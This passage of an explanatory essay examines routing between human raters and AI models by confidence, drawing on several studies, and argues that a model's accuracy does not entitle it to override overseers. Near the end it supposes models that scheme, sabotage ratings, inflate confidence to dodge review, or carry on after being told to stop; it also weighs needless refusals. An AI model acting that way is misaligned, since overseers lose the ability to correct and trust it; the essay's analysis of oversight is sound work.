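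Letting people overrule the AI everywhere would therefore have done a lot of damage. Whether the person or the AI should prevail depended on which of the two groups a sentence belonged to, and the AI's confidence was a good enough guide to the group.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so their result somewhat overstates it. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. In a later round with more practised raters, routing reached 90.3%.

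Shi and colleagues had much less success on their eight tests of oversight. They tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure, rescaling method, and pairing of model with raters. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

That comparison is demanding because a developer would not know in advance whether the people or the model would do better on a given test. Across all 3,163 evaluation items, choosing whichever side agreed more with itself raised accuracy from 67.0% for Claude Sonnet alone to 67.9%. Choosing perfectly between the two on every item would have reached 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement.

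The confidence scores were the weak point. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, its stated confidence ranks them correctly about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. Rescaling the scores made them match average accuracy better but did not reliably help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing.

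People did not always win most disagreements when Sonnet's confidence was low. Among questions where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people won 33 disagreements on the test of cultural knowledge and Sonnet won 17. On the reasoning puzzles, people won 11 and Sonnet won 17, although a difference that small could be chance. Sonnet's low confidence may mean that a person knows better, or that the question is hard for everyone.

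Some routers hardly used people. One that Shi and colleagues fitted to past results always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 cases where the human committee was right and Gemini was wrong.

Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Jain and colleagues worked on one task and measured confidence with up to 50 runs, while Shi and colleagues used five runs and fitted their rules across very different tasks. Routing seems to work when a developer has a good confidence measure for a specific task, but it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere without testing.

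### Errors the model is sure about

Even a successful router of this kind leaves some errors out of human reach, because people who decide only when the model is unsure cannot correct the errors it makes confidently. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that the router never gave to people, so no human verdict could have changed them.

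The problem was worse in the safety tests, which covered unsafe robot tasks, deceptive messages and suspicious agents. Three routers all missed the same 59% or so of the useful human corrections in these tests, but only 3% to 4% in the other five. One router used the model's consistency to choose who should answer, and the other two used a language model that read the question.

In 39 cases, people correctly refused an unsafe household task that Sonnet accepted in all five of its answers, and there were 18 such cases for Gemini. The router sided with the model whenever the human and the model were equally confident, so the human refusals had no effect. A model's repeated answers can agree because it has a fixed misconception, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

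Asking a model to assess the person's correction may not help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and had models revise them with and without feedback describing the problem. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had feedback, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected version just 54.6% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so Gemini 3.1 Pro did not necessarily prefer the wrong version in the rest.

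When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions by a smaller model, it chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. A model therefore seems to have some of the same blind spots as a judge that it has as a writer. With feedback from real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected version in only 34% to 54% of cases. That result is less certain, because another AI verdict determined which version was correct, and those verdicts agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations.

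A developer has at least three ways to give people a say over confident errors.

#### Random audits

People can review a random sample of outputs regardless of the AI's confidence. Suppose they judge a tenth of the 1,638 confident sentences in the fact-checking experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on about 37 of the 164 sentences and be right in only about 10 of those disagreements. Always using the human verdict would fix about 10 wrong verdicts but overturn about 27 right ones, so somebody should look up the facts in each disputed case.

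Such an audit would directly fix only about 10 of the 125 confident errors. It is more useful for finding errors that follow a pattern. If 39 of a model's errors involve unsafe household tasks, a random tenth of its outputs has a 98% chance of including at least one, and will include about four on average. Once the developer recognises the pattern, people can review all tasks of that kind.

Audits are much worse at finding rare errors. If a particular dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a random audit of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

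#### Different weights for different tasks

If people are better than the model at a certain kind of task, their verdicts can count for more there, even when the model is confident. Unsafe household tasks look like a good candidate, since people were right in 48 of their 50 disagreements with Sonnet over the ones that named specific objects and actions.

But the advantage depends on the model. When people disagreed with Gemini on the same kind of task, they were right 20 times and wrong eight times. On safe tasks, they were right once and wrong 15 times against Sonnet, but right 13 times and wrong 14 times against Gemini. A developer who replaced Sonnet with Gemini and kept the same weights would probably give people too much influence on unsafe tasks and too little on safe ones.

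Rules based on general descriptions of human strengths fared poorly. Shi and colleagues instructed a routing model using patterns from an earlier study, such as that people were supposedly better at web searches and at noticing social manipulation. Compared with using the AI for everything, this router raised accuracy by 4.6 points on deceptive messages but lowered it by 6.9 points on cultural knowledge. Its average accuracy across the eight tests was 1.1 points lower, which could be chance.

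The routing model also applied the rules inconsistently. When the researchers added examples to its instructions, it changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as mechanical work when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI.

Task-specific weights should therefore come from gold items for the actual task, tested with the same model and reviewers. The developer needs to update the weights because people improve with practice and models change. Only items on which the person and the model disagree show whose verdict should prevail, so a large test may contain few useful cases. The weights will help only with the kinds of error that the developer has thought to test.

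#### Weighing the cost of each error

An objection that is probably mistaken can still be worth acting on if a missed error would be serious. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged output is wrong, and suppose that a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. Accepting the output then has an expected cost of *pk*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejecting it is better when

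*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If a missed error costs nine times as much as a false alarm, for example, the developer should reject any output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For one reviewer with false-alarm rate *f* and catch rate *d*, checking a model with accuracy *a*, the same condition is

*k* > *af* / ((1 − *a*)*d*)

The table applies it to the three raters at the start of this section.

| Who objects | Chance that the output is wrong | Reject if a missed error costs more than |
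|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 only | 37% | 1.7 false alarms |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 9% | 11 false alarms |
| Rater 2 only | 2.6% | 37 false alarms |
| Nobody | 0.8% | 131 false alarms |

Rater 1's lone objection should usually stop an AI agent from deleting a database, but not from using an unusual word in an email. In the last row, the possible harm is so great that the developer needs a better safeguard than even unanimous approval from these raters.

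The developer can also pay for a further check. A check that always finds the truth is the best choice if it costs less than both *pk* and 1 − *p*. For rater 1's lone objection, the limit is 37% of the cost of a false alarm if both errors are equally costly, and 63% if a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm. In the second case, rejecting the output would be cheaper than a check that costs more than the limit.

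The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output prevents all its harm. That assumption is reasonable when rejection stops an action, but less so when the reviewer has to write a replacement, because the replacement may also be wrong.

Two of Shi and colleagues' routers show the trade-off. Both paired people with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on household tasks. One router kept 59 of 63 useful human refusals of unsafe tasks but added 16 needless refusals of safe ones, while the other kept 30 and added seven. The more cautious router therefore prevents 29 more unsafe actions but adds nine more needless refusals, so it is the better choice unless a needless refusal does more than three times as much harm as an unsafe action.

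That calculation depends on how common safe requests are. If the ratio of safe to unsafe requests were 100 times as high in real use, the nine extra refusals would become 900. The cautious router would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe action did more than about 31 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That could still be true if the unsafe action might start a fire.

Weighing how bad each kind of error would be does not solve the problem of confident errors, because it can change the decision only after someone has objected. If a missed error would be disastrous, a person should review the output however confident the model is. The developer should also not treat five identical answers as certainty, because if the model's estimated chance of error is zero, no value of *k* is high enough to justify acting on a human objection. The developer should instead use the error rate measured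 on similar outputs, such as the roughly 8% of confident verdicts that the AI fact-checker got wrong.

### Less weight in training does not mean less authority

A model needs a much stronger justification for ignoring a human's decision than a developer needs for giving some human labels less weight in training, even though the same statistics may seem to support both. The developer is estimating which answers are right, while the model is taking control of what happens.

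Suppose a model and its supervisor must each judge whether it is safe to continue a task. The model is right 95% of the time and the supervisor 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

If these judgements later become training data, the developer has good reason to give the model's judgements more weight than the supervisor's. That does not mean the model should carry on when the supervisor tells it to stop.

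A dissenting overseer should sometimes prevail, partly because an unnecessary delay often does little harm, while some actions cannot be undone. The overseer is right in about one of every six disagreements, so stopping is the better choice if wrongly continuing the task would do more than 4.75 times as much harm as stopping needlessly.

The 95% is also an average over past cases with known answers, so it may not apply to an unfamiliar situation or to a model whose behaviour has changed since the test. The model's confidence is no safeguard, because the model can be confidently wrong. If each model could decide when it was accurate enough to ignore people, a faulty model could ignore the people trying to correct it.

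Deliberate deception would make this worse. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI systems might scheme and sabotage the rating of outputs, and they argue against fully trusting AI raters until people can monitor them better. A model that wanted to avoid review could report high confidence or do well on the tests that determine how much weight it is given. This possibility is a reason not to let a model's measured accuracy determine whether overseers can stop it.

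Human decisions can also express preferences rather than predictions. An owner who tells an AI assistant not to send an email may not want it sent. Jain and colleagues note that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A model's prediction that most people would want the email sent does not give the model permission to send it.

Mistakes in how much weight training gives a rater are also easier to correct. If the developer keeps the original labels, someone can restore the rater's influence and retrain the model. This works only if people can still stop the model and change it. A model that has learned to disregard their decisions may both cause a mistake and prevent people from correcting it.

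People issue bad instructions, and a supervisor who often stops useful work can do real harm. But a model can stop when told to and still explain why it disagrees, show its evidence and request a second person's opinion. It can also decline to help with something harmful, because declining, unlike ignoring an order to stop, leaves people free to stop or correct the model.

People can still give a model more independence where it has proved reliable. The developers who let the AI fact-checker decide 1,638 sentences delegated a limited task and could take it back. Routing becomes riskier if the model's confidence determines which outputs people are allowed to see, because the model then partly controls its own oversight. To prevent this, people should be able to open and overrule any output, and should choose some of the outputs they review by a method the model cannot influence.
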